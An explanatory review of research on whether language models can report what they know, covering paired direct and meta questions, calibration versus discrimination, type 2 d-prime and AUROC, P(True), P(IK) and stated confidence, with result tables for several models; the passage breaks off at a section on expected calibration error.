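# Can language models know when they do not know? Comparing a model's answers with its reports of what it knows

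## What it means for a language model to know that it does not know

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer a few letters at a time. One can ask it the question directly or ask whether it knows the answer, and the two replies often disagree. Researchers study these disagreements partly because a model that could tell which of its answers are wrong would be much safer to rely on. They also want to find out whether a model has any information about its own knowledge to report.

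In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked a small model which type of coal is brown and fibrous, and it correctly answered "lignite". When they put "Do you know the answer?" before the same question in a fresh conversation, the model said it did not know. On another trivia question, the model said it did not know when asked directly, but gave a detailed false answer when "Do you know the answer?" came first. On a third question, about a museum, it gave a different false answer to each wording.

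Park and colleagues chose these cases to demonstrate a training method that fixed them, so they do not show how often such cases occur. The researchers had turned off the randomness in the model's output, so the added words changed the reply, rather than chance.

A *direct question* asks the model for an answer, as in "Which city does David Soul come from?" A *meta question* asks about the model's own knowledge, as in "Do you know the answer to the following question?" In their main experiments, Park and colleagues add an instruction to return only "Yes" if the model knows the answer and is sure of it, and only "No" if it does not know or is uncertain. (In the coal example, the model was free to reply at length, so it could respond to a meta question with an invented answer.) Because the instruction covers both knowledge and certainty, a "No" from a model that would have answered correctly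 is not always an error, since the right answer may have been the model's most likely one but still not very likely.

### How a model produces an answer

Models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

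$$P(a \mid q) = P(a_1 \mid q) \times P(a_2 \mid q, a_1) \times \dots \times P(a_n \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

Here $q$ is the question and $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the tokens of the answer. If a model gave "lig" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and "nite" 0.9 as the second, "lignite" would have a probability of 0.54.

A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, so the same question gets the same answer every time. At temperature 1 it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, and each draw is called a *sample*. "Lignite" would come up in about 54 of 100 samples.

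The model therefore assigns a probability to every answer. The "Yes" or "No" that follows a meta question is one more token, which the model computes from a different text, and nothing in the procedure makes the model base that token on the answer's probability. The probability of a string of words also differs from the probability that the words are true. *Inside-Out* (2025), a paper on facts that models hold but do not express, illustrates this with the location of the Empire State Building. "NYC" and "New York City" are both correct, and they split the probability between them.

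Separate conversations matter for a similar reason. A model's parameters, the numbers set by training, stay the same across conversations, but the text of one conversation is absent from another. Park and colleagues put the direct question and the meta question in separate conversations so that the model could not merely endorse an answer it had just written. The drawback is that the two replies come from unconnected runs. A person who says "I don't know" has usually just tried to remember and failed, but the model in a fresh conversation has no such attempt to look back on.

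### What counts as knowing

This leaves open what it would take for the model to know that the coal is lignite. Researchers have often credited a model with knowing a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is", but *Defining Knowledge* (2024) points out that the same model may complete a paraphrase of the sentence differently. Its survey found that philosophers and computer scientists prefer different definitions of knowledge. *Inside-Out* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a model knows the answer to a question to the degree that it scores correct answers above plausible incorrect ones, however the question is phrased.

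Most work on self-reports uses a simpler definition, that a model knows an answer if it reliably gives that answer when asked. On this view, knowledge comes in degrees, and repeated sampling can measure it. Reliability requires correctness as well as consistency. *KScope* (2025) sorts a model's answers by whether they agree with each other and whether they include the correct one. A model may consistently give the right answer, vary among several answers that include the right one, have no preference, vary among wrong answers, or consistently give one wrong answer. Asking again does not reveal ignorance in the last case, because the model's answers are as consistent as when it is right.

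A model can also fail a question every time and still have some knowledge of the answer. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, a definition of "unilateralism", the belief that countries should run their foreign relations without consulting others. The model answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. But it picked "unilateralism" from four options in every order the researchers tried, and it produced the word in all 20 samples when told that it begins with *u*. When the researchers rejected its wrong answer and let it say whether the word was on the tip of its tongue, it replied that it did not know the word.

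That reply was accurate if knowing a word means producing it on request, but not if recognising it is enough. Xia and colleagues call the episode unusually clean, though their controls cannot distinguish whether a first letter helps a model retrieve a stored word or search for one that fits. The episode still shows that a self-report is right or wrong only relative to some test of knowledge, and that the same report can be right under one test and wrong under another.

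Even the plain test can miss words that a model would sometimes produce. A word that a model produces on one draw in ten has a 35% chance of not appearing in 10 samples and a 12% chance of not appearing in 20. Asking a single direct question is a much cruder test than taking either number of samples.

### Three kinds of not knowing

"I don't know" can be the right reply for different reasons. The model may lack a fact that other people have, because its training texts barely mentioned it or because the event happened after training ended. The answer may be unknown to everyone, in which case more detail would not supply it. The question itself may be ambiguous, leave out something essential, or rest on a false premise.

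Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, give an example of a question with missing information. A dog's owner says that a vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The question becomes easy once the owner supplies the weight, whereas an unsolved scientific problem stays unsolved however fully one describes it. The benchmark, a standard set of test questions, contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. The researchers sort these into finer groups, including separate ones for outdated information and questions of personal viewpoint, and say that the groups overlap.

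A question tests a model's self-knowledge only when the model itself may lack the fact. A careful reader can see that the dog's weight is missing from the question without knowing anything about the model. Nobody can tell from the coal question alone whether a particular model will get it right. How hard the question looks is some guide, but the model can use that guide too. One reason to run the comparison on simple trivia, as Park and colleagues do, is that the questions have short, settled answers, so a "No" has to be about what the model knows.

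The distinction also matters for interpreting results. The models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested in 2025 handled questions that have no known answer but struggled with the other groups of questions. A model that correctly declines to predict the far future may have learned what unanswerable questions look like, which would not help it with the question about lignite.

### Calibration and discrimination

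A model's confidence is *calibrated* if, among all the answers to which it gives confidence $c$, a fraction $c$ are correct. Suppose a model answers ten trivia questions, states its confidence as 80% every time, and gets eight right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, because 80% is the only value of $c$ it gives and 80% of its answers are correct.

This model's confidence doesn't help someone who wants to throw out the two wrong answers, because it is the same for all ten. The model lacks *discrimination*, the ability to separate the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong, regardless of how confident it is overall.

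Now suppose that the model gives 99% to each of the eight right answers and 95% to each of the two wrong ones. Discrimination is perfect, since a threshold of 97% separates the right answers from the wrong ones, but calibration is terrible because both answers at 95% are wrong. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) works through a two-answer version of both cases and concludes that discrimination and calibration are logically independent.

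Good calibration does not show that a model knows which facts it has. Park and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 80% of the time and reports 99% confidence. Lowering the reported confidence to 80% nearly removes the calibration error but does not make the model any better at picking out its own mistakes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) considers a well-calibrated model that is wrong a quarter of the time. Withholding its least confident answers until its errors fall to 5% would also discard more than half of its correct answers.

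The coal example doesn't show which kind of failure occurred. The model may say "I don't know" too often in general, but still say it more often on questions it would get wrong. Or its denials may be unrelated to which questions it would get wrong. Distinguishing these possibilities requires many questions and a score that doesn't depend on how readily the model says "Yes" overall.

### What the tests borrow from psychology

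Psychologists faced the same problem with people decades earlier. They call monitoring and regulating one's own thinking *metacognition*, which here mostly means judging what one knows. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) observe that the word has become popular among language-model researchers since 2023 without a clear definition. Some use it for little more than a model revising its own output.

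Much of this work builds on an experiment in Hart (1965), *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, which studied the common feeling of knowing something that one cannot recall at the moment. Participants first tried to answer general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For the questions they failed, they predicted whether they would recognise the answer if they saw it. Then they took a multiple-choice test, with Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter as the options for the planet. This test makes it possible to check the feeling of knowing, because recognition can reveal a memory that the person could not recall.

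In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, Hart found the feeling of knowing a relatively accurate guide to what was in memory. Later findings were less favorable. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, describe the feeling's accuracy as typically reliably above chance but far from perfect. In their own experiment with 32 students, the correlation between the feeling and later recognition was 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They attribute part of the shortfall to the recognition test, because people can get the answer by a lucky guess or by eliminating the other options.

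Hart's experiment corresponds only loosely to the language model case. His participants judged only the questions they had just failed to answer, while a model is asked a meta question about every question, without first trying to answer it. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) describes a closer human counterpart, a very fast preliminary feeling of knowing that determines whether a person searches memory at all. The paper compares this feeling to the judgment of a quiz-show contestant who signals before having the answer.

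Nelson and Narens also supplied the vocabulary that later researchers use. They divide thinking into an object level, which does the remembering, and a meta level, which keeps a model of the object level. *Monitoring* is the flow of information up to the meta level. *Control* is the flow back down, which starts, continues or stops an activity. In one experiment they cite, students studied each item until they were sure of recalling it perfectly, and then recalled 49%. The students had relied on very inaccurate monitoring to decide when to stop studying. A meta question tests a language model's monitoring, while declining to answer or looking the answer up is control. A model could be good at monitoring and poor at control, or the reverse.

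Nelson and Narens treat what people say about their own minds as behaviour to compare with performance, much as a student of optics examines a telescope to learn where it distorts. A model's "Yes, I know" should be treated the same way. We can count how often it is right without first deciding whether anything like introspection lies behind it.

It also matters whether the judgment comes before the answer (prospective) or after it (retrospective). In *But I Was So Sure!* (Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń, 2016), people worked on anagrams and then decided whether a word on the screen was the solution. Their confidence tracked their accuracy in every condition, but less closely when they gave it before responding. *Metacognition about the past and future* (Fleming, Massoni and colleagues, 2016) compares the two judgments within a single perceptual task and cites several lines of evidence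 that they rest on different cues. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that language models also judge better after answering in most subjects, though the advantage is modest for factual recall. A meta question in a fresh conversation is prospective in a strong sense, because the model has no answer in front of it to assess.

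## The paired test: answering a question and saying whether one knows the answer

Researchers need to put many questions to a model both ways to distinguish a model that says "I don't know" too often from one whose denials are random. Park and colleagues took their questions from TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia questions with short factual answers. One prompt tells the model to answer "with keywords", followed by the question. The other puts the meta question, with its "Yes" or "No" instruction, before the same question. Each prompt starts a new conversation. If the question is where David Soul comes from, a model might reply "Chicago" in one conversation and "No" in the other, and the researchers would record a right answer with a "No".

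Trivia suits the purpose because it needs almost no reasoning, so a model that cannot name the actor's home town has probably failed to retrieve one fact. A model that fails at a long calculation may have known every fact it needed and made a mistake in the working. Asking for keywords keeps the answers short and easier to mark. The researchers chose "Yes" or "No" over a numerical rating because people who rate their confidence on a scale tend to pick values near the middle, so their ratings partly reflect how they use scales.

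The separate conversations keep the model from endorsing its own answer, and they also keep the meta question from affecting that answer. If the model had first said "Yes" to the meta question, it might then have given an answer that it would otherwise have declined to give.

A model asked in a new conversation has no failed attempt to look back on, which might put it at a disadvantage. In a related test by Xia and colleagues, however, looking back at a failed attempt did not make models' reports more informative. The models could recognise some of the words they had failed to produce but not others, so accurate reports would say "tip of the tongue" more often for the recognisable words. In a new conversation, the reports did not distinguish the two groups. The researchers then asked in the original conversation, after rejecting the wrong answer. In four of eight settings, the models now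 reported the feeling for 78% to 99% of their failures, but the odds ratio was still 1.06, where 1 means that the report is equally likely for both groups. The experiment covered only failures, whereas the paired test has to separate failures from successes.

### Four outcomes, and why agreement misleads

Each question falls into one of four cells in a table, depending on whether the model answers correctly and whether it says it knows the answer. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) treats this table as the starting point for every measure of how well confidence tracks accuracy.

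| | Model says "Yes" | Model says "No" |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | hit | miss |
| **Wrong answer** | false alarm | correct rejection |

The terms "type 1" and "type 2" come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell a faint signal from noise. In a type 1 task, a person judges something in the outside world, while in a type 2 task, they judge their own answer, and the "signal" is that the answer is right.

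Hits and correct rejections together give the share of questions on which a model's self-report agrees with its result. Park and colleagues report this share, which they call raw alignment, but warn against relying on it. A model that answers 90% of the questions correctly can reach 90% agreement by saying "Yes" to all of them, without any information about which ones it knows. On very hard questions, a model can also reach high agreement by always saying "No".

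In their tests in other languages, Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, answered about 10% of a set of questions correctly in Spanish and about 3% in Korean. Its self-reports agreed with the results on 24% of the Spanish questions and 73% of the Korean ones. Because the model got nearly everything wrong in both languages, agreement mostly measured how often it said "No". On a score that corrects for this, its self-reports were better in Spanish.

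### Type 2 d-prime and AUROC

The corrected score is *type 2 d-prime*. It uses two rates. The hit rate $H$ is the share of correctly answered questions to which the model says "Yes". The false alarm rate $F$ is the share of wrongly answered questions to which it says "Yes". The score is

$$d'_{\text{type 2}} = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1.

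The formula assumes that every question produces some level of confidence inside the model. These levels form one bell curve for questions the model gets right and another, centred lower, for questions it gets wrong. The model says "Yes" whenever its confidence exceeds its *response threshold*. Type 2 d-prime is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in units of their shared standard deviation. A lenient model that says "Yes" to 84% of the questions it gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong scores 1. A strict model with rates of 50% and 16% also scores 1, because the two models differ only in their threshold. A model that says "Yes" equally often to both kinds of question scores 0.

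Park and colleagues describe 0.5 as low sensitivity, 1 as moderate and 2.5 or more as close to perfect.

A bare "Yes" hides how close the call was. For the open models, the researchers therefore also read off the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible replies and computed

$$D = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" 0.45, $D$ is 0.4. The *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly has a higher $D$ than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a curve that plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. Because the AUROC covers every threshold, it doesn't depend on which one the model uses.

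### Three commercial models

Park and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their published table leaves out the hit and false alarm rates, but readers can calculate them from the other columns.

| | GPT 5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 85.24% | 92.68% | 93.19% |
| Questions given a "Yes" | 92.59% | 96.34% | 82.20% |
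| "Yes" replies where the answer was wrong | 12.25% | 6.72% | 4.35% |
| "No" replies where the answer was right | 53.95% | 76.98% | 81.81% |
| Raw agreement | 84.66% | 90.71% | 81.87% |
| Hit rate (derived) | 95% | 97% | 84% |
| False alarm rate (derived) | 77% | 88% | 53% |
| Type 2 d-prime | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

Out of 1,000 questions, GPT 5.2 would answer about 852 correctly and 148 wrongly. It would reply "Yes" to 926 when asked whether it knows the answer, and 12.25% of those, about 113, would be questions it gets wrong. It would therefore reply "Yes" for 113 of the 148 questions it gets wrong, or 77%. The other 812 "Yes" replies would be for questions it gets right, a hit rate of 95% out of 852. The two rates, 95% and 77%, correspond to about 1.68 and 0.73 standard deviations on the bell curve, and the difference before rounding is the published 0.94.

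All three models therefore answered "Yes" to the meta question for most of the questions they got wrong. Each would also have had higher raw agreement if it had always answered "Yes", because its agreement would then have equalled its accuracy. Claude's agreement would have been more than 11 percentage points higher. Gemini has the highest agreement and the lowest d-prime, and Park and colleagues attribute the high agreement mainly to its tendency to answer "Yes" combined with its high accuracy.

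The replies still help to identify wrong answers. For all three models, an answer is between three and five times as likely to be wrong if the model said "No" when asked whether it knew the answer than if it said "Yes". If someone had each model answer 1,000 such questions and checked every answer with a "No" by hand, they would check 178 of Claude's answers and find 32 of its 68 mistakes. They would check 74 of GPT 5.2's answers and find 34 of its 148 mistakes, but checking 37 of Gemini's answers would find only 8 of its 73 mistakes.

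Claude's "No" replies are evidence of self-knowledge, even though about 82% of them fell on questions that it answered correctly. Claude answered 93% of all the questions correctly, so if its "No" replies had nothing to do with its mistakes, about 93% of them would have fallen on correct answers.

The prompt also reserves "Yes" for answers that the model is sure of, but does not specify how sure it must be. Claude may apply a stricter standard than the other two, or it may be more reluctant to say "Yes" to anything; these explanations cannot be told apart from the table. Either way, most of those "No" replies could be reasonable caution, and comparing how often the models deny knowing a correct answer would mostly compare their thresholds for saying "Yes".

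### Open models

The smaller open models did much worse. In the main comparison, five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters scored from 0.04 to 0.64 before Park and colleagues trained them to report what they know.

| Model | Accuracy | Hit rate (derived) | False alarm rate (derived) | Type 2 d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 4B | 47% | 20% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 58% | 50% | 0.20 |
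| Llama3.2 3B | 54% | 17% | 12% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% | 48% | 24% | 0.64 |

Gemma's "Yes" and "No" carried almost no information about whether its answers were correct. Llama illustrates why the threshold for saying "Yes" needs separate treatment. Its self-reports were slightly better than chance at picking out correct answers, but its raw agreement was just under 50%. Its main problem was that it said "Yes" to only 15% of the questions, although it answered more than half of them correctly.

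Qwen2.5 14B, which the researchers tested separately, had a d-prime of 0.90, close to GPT 5.2 and well above Gemini 3 Flash. Its published accuracy, agreement and d-prime imply a hit rate of about 44% and a false alarm rate of about 15%, compared with 95% and 77% for GPT 5.2. The two models separate their right answers from their wrong ones about equally well, but they would seem very different in use, because Qwen denies knowing most of the answers it gets right, while GPT 5.2 claims to know most of the answers it gets wrong.

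Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models score higher. But size doesn't fully explain the score, because Qwen1.5 14B, an earlier model the same size as Qwen2.5 14B, scored only 0.21. Accuracy doesn't fully explain it either. Gemini 3 Flash answered 93% of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5 7B answered 50%, but their scores differ by only 0.04.

The three smaller Qwen2.5 models scored between 0.19 and 0.73 on three other collections of factual questions, and the 7B model scored highest on each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions that call for reasoning, the same three models answered 75% to 79% of the questions correctly but scored only 0.08 to 0.25, and the 7B model no longer scored highest. Park and colleagues suggest that this is because one can often tell at once whether one knows a fact, but may have to try a problem to find out whether one can solve it. A meta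 question that forbids trying is therefore a poor test of whether a model can judge which problems it can solve.

### Is the score independent of the threshold?

Park and colleagues chose type 2 d-prime largely because it is supposed to remove the effect of a general tendency to say "Yes" or "No". Psychologists had used it for the same purpose, and several concluded that it does not remove that effect. Maniscalco and Lau (2012) argued in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* that response bias influenced the measures then available. Fleming and Lau call the score problematic because it assumes that the two confidence curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. They cite a proof that, in the standard two-choice task, this assumption cannot hold for type 2 judgments if it holds for the task itself. They also cite simulations in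 which the score changed with the threshold. Rahnev (2025) compared 17 measures on large human datasets in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, but left out Kunimoto's earlier version of the score because it rests on wrong assumptions about the curves.

The proof concerns people choosing between two options, such as whether a faint pattern was there or not. An open trivia question doesn't offer two options, so whether the objection applies to language models has to be tested. Maniscalco and Lau's (2014) textbook chapter, *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, describes the test to use. Researchers change only the observer's threshold and record the hit and false alarm rates at each setting. A score is free of bias only if it stays the same at every point on the resulting curve.

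Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, ran something close to this test. He asked four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 5,000 TriviaQA questions and 3,000 questions from another collection. He measured confidence by the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, rather than by a "Yes" or "No". He varied the threshold and plotted $\Phi^{-1}(H)$ against $\Phi^{-1}(F)$. The points form a straight line if the two confidence curves are bell-shaped, and the line has a slope of 1 if the curves are also equally wide.

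The lines were almost perfectly straight, so the bell shape is a good description. But the slopes on TriviaQA ranged from 0.78 for Mistral-7B-Instruct to 1.18 for Llama-3-8B-Base. When the slope isn't 1, type 2 d-prime depends on the threshold, and one can calculate by how much from the published fits. Mistral would score 0.82 with a threshold lenient enough to accept 80% of its wrong answers, and 1.29 with one strict enough to accept only 10%. Llama-3-8B-Base's score would instead fall from 1.76 at the lenient threshold to 1.38 at the strict one, so no single correction would suit every model.

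This matters for the commercial models because their thresholds were so different. Gemini accepted 88% of its wrong answers and Claude 53%. If Gemini's line had Mistral's slope, Gemini would have scored about 0.93 at Claude's false alarm rate, practically the same as Claude. With the slope of Llama-3-8B-Base, it would have scored about 0.47. Nobody has measured the slope for Gemini's "Yes" and "No" replies, and it may well be close to 1. Until someone does, the gap between Gemini and the other two is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than the published scores suggest, and we can't tell whether GPT 5.2 or Claude, which nearly tied, did better.

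Park and colleagues' figures for two Qwen2.5 models suggest another problem. If the two curves are equally wide, d-prime equals $\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$. Qwen2.5 7B has an AUROC of 0.676, which gives a d-prime of 0.65, close to the published 0.64. Qwen2.5 1.5B has an AUROC of 0.672, which gives 0.63, but its published d-prime is only 0.20. The probabilities that the smaller model gives to "Yes" and "No" rank its answers almost as well as the larger model's do, but its actual replies barely distinguish among them. Its low d-prime therefore seems to reflect where the boundary between "Yes" and "No" falls, and someone who looked only at the replies would greatly underestimate the information available.

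AUROC is a better measure than d-prime when researchers can see the model's probabilities, because it doesn't assume anything about the shape of the curves. There seems to be little reason for a paired test on an open model to report d-prime alone.

### Scores that allow for difficulty

The AUROC has its own weakness, because it can depend on how hard the task is. Fleming and Lau give the example of a person guessing between two options. Half of the guesses are right by luck, and no amount of self-knowledge could identify which ones. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, make the same objection to most studies of language models. They argue that a difference in how well two models judge themselves may only reflect a difference in how well they do the task.

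The usual remedy is *meta-d′*, a score that Maniscalco and Lau introduced. It is the level of task ability an ideal observer would need to produce the real observer's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the real observer's actual ability gives an efficiency, where 1 means that the ratings reflect all the information behind the answers.

Servajean and Servajean applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models made simple two-way choices, such as whether a sentence was missing a "the", and then rated their confidence. The efficiencies were all above 0.5 and reliably below 1, so the models' confidence reflected much of the available information but not all of it. Efficiency compares models more fairly than raw AUROC does. However, the test covers only confidence in an answer already given, and spotting a missing word has little to do with knowing facts.

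The remedy doesn't work for trivia, because meta-d′ needs a choice between two options and an open question has countless possible answers. Park and colleagues rejected it for this reason, though the survey by Liu and colleagues mistakenly lists their work among estimates of meta-d′. Cacioli tried it on open questions in an earlier version of his paper but withdrew that analysis after finding that the ratio stays near 1 whatever the model does.

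The problem may also be less serious for trivia. A model that guesses an actor's home town is seldom right by luck, so few of its correct answers are flukes it couldn't have foreseen. Among Cacioli's four models, greater accuracy did not bring a higher AUROC on TriviaQA. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct was the most accurate, at 63%, and had the lowest AUROC, 0.76, while Llama-3-8B-Base was the least accurate, at 48%, and had the highest, 0.85. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but they count against the idea that accuracy drives the score. The mix of questions could still matter, because a set that combines famous facts with very obscure ones is easier to sort into known and unknown than a set of uniformly moderate difficulty.

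Cacioli replaced meta-d′ with a measure from information theory, which divides the information that confidence gives about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness. It doesn't assume bell curves. In his four models, the log-probability of the answer removed between 15% and 30% of the uncertainty on TriviaQA. Applying the same formula to the commercial models' published figures gives about 7% for Claude, 5.5% for GPT 5.2 and 2% for Gemini, the same order as their d-prime scores. These figures are lower partly because a single "Yes" or "No" can carry less information than a graded signal, so they don't show that the commercial models have less self-knowledge. This measure, too, depends on the threshold, because a model that says "No" to only 4% of questions can't convey much information by doing so.

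### When few errors are left

A false alarm rate is calculated only from the questions a model got wrong, and accurate models get few wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, Claude got about 68 wrong and Gemini about 73. If some of those answers were right but marked wrong, the score would change a good deal.

Marking errors are common enough to worry about. Cacioli first marked his models' answers with a program that compared them with lists of accepted answers. When he checked the program against 1,200 human judgments, he found that it had marked wrong 53% of the answers that people accepted from one model, and 26% from another. It failed when a model put the correct name inside a longer sentence, so it penalised wordy models most. Correcting the program raised Mistral's accuracy by 13 percentage points and moved the model from first to third of four on the information measure. The main finding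 of the earlier versions, that the most accurate models had the least informative confidence, no longer held in that form.

Park and colleagues do not state their rule for marking an answer right. A program seems to have done the marking, since they mention that a model with no knowledge of some invented facts got 1.45% of the questions about them "right" by accidentally matching generic keywords. Asking for keywords should have prevented most of Cacioli's problem, but it does not help when the reference answer is outdated or wrong.

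Suppose, for example, that the marker rejects a model's right answers to 2% of the questions because the reference answers are faulty, and that the model says "Yes" to these questions as often as to others it gets right. Removing these questions from the errors would raise Claude's score from 0.95 to about 1.3. It would raise Qwen2.5 7B's score only from 0.64 to 0.67, because that model has roughly 500 errors per 1,000 questions. A comparison between an accurate model and an inaccurate one on the same questions is therefore biased against the accurate one, by an amount that depends on the quality of the answer key.

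The three commercial models date from late 2025. If a model is right 98% of the time and 2% of the answer key is wrong, errors in the key could produce as many apparent mistakes as the model's real ones, and TriviaQA would then be nearly useless for measuring self-knowledge. Testing more accurate models properly will require harder questions and manual checks of the answers marked wrong.

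## Stated confidence before and after answering

Researchers often ask a model for a probability instead of a "Yes" or "No". They can ask before the model answers, when it can judge only the question, or afterwards, when it can judge a particular answer. The standard versions of both questions come from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic of four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Most of the work was on plain text predictors, without the further training that turns such a model into an assistant.

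### P(True)

*P(True)* is the probability a model gives that an answer already on the page is correct. Kadavath and colleagues first sampled an answer to the direct question. They then wrote a new prompt with the question, the proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False", and read off the probabilities of the two options. Later studies such as *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) turn these into one number in the same way as for "Yes" and "No":

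$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A}) + P(\text{B})}$$

Without examples in the prompt, models gave most answers a P(True) near 50%, and calibration was poor. Adding solved examples mainly improved calibration rather than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped. For the third president of the United States, the list might contain James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and, twice, Thomas Jefferson. A model judging "James Monroe" then has evidence that it gave another answer more often. The list helped less with long answers, such as computer programs.

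P(True) rates an answer, not the model's own knowledge. The prompt would look the same if someone else had proposed James Monroe, and a model usually has no explicit way to tell which text it wrote. It also tends to find its own answers plausible. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could judge smaller models' answers more easily. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that calibration improved by up to 26% when the prompt presented the model's answer as the user's.

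### P(IK)

*P(IK)*, short for "probability that I know", is a model's estimate, made before answering, of the probability that its answer will be correct. The true value is the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct. To train models to predict it, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were correct, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" into the training set. They trained the whole model on these labels, along with a value head, a small added output that gives the estimate as a number at the last token of the question. They also tried training models to state a percentage in words, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

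On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. The researchers then tested it on other tasks and compared it with a version trained on all of them except the mathematical word problems.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on more tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
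| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training only on trivia taught the model something about which sums it could do, but much less about which passages it could complete. Calibration transferred even less well, and the model gave low probabilities to all the passages.

P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, although its training used only bare questions. The largest model gave 18% for "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. Across the trivia questions, a relevant article raised P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones. For the word problems, longer hints generally raised it more, and hints taken from a different problem lowered it. Hints that led to a wrong answer still raised it somewhat, but less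 than good hints did. P(IK) thus estimates whether the model can answer with the help it has been given, not only whether it remembers a fact.

A high P(IK) doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows much, either. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks a number in that range at random will be right about 75% of the time.

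Larger models can make a similar prediction without a trained value head. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, asked models whether they could answer a question correctly and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". In the Qwen2.5 family, the AUROC was 0.52 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 0.82 for the 32-billion-parameter model. After the researchers trained seven models on new facts, all seven answered more questions correctly, but AUROC fell for six. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen went from 39% to 51% correct while its AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.52, close to chance. If the models had made their predictions by looking up the answer, those predictions should have reflected the new facts, although the training may also have disrupted the "yes" and "no" replies in general.

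### Percentages in words

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *Beyond Calibration* does this before and after the model answers. The first prompt contains only the question and an instruction not to solve it, and the second contains the question and the model's answer. This method works with any commercial model, whereas P(True) in its original form requires token probabilities. Some recent studies use the name P(True) for a number that the model writes out, which is a different measurement.

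Small models often state nearly the same confidence every time. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that assistant models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Some replies contain no usable number. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini on 50 competition mathematics problems. Only three had a readable confidence, and the average was 92% on problems that the model mostly got wrong.

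A written number, like a bare "Yes", doesn't show how close the model came to writing something else. Suppose a model rating its confidence from 0 to 9 gives the token "9" a probability of 0.6 and "7" a probability of 0.4. It will probably reply 9, but the weighted average is 8.2. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that weighting the digits this way made stated confidence more useful for deciding which answers to keep, without extra computation. But the method requires token probabilities, and the main advantage of asking in words is that it works without them.

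### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts answers into groups, or bins, by confidence. It takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

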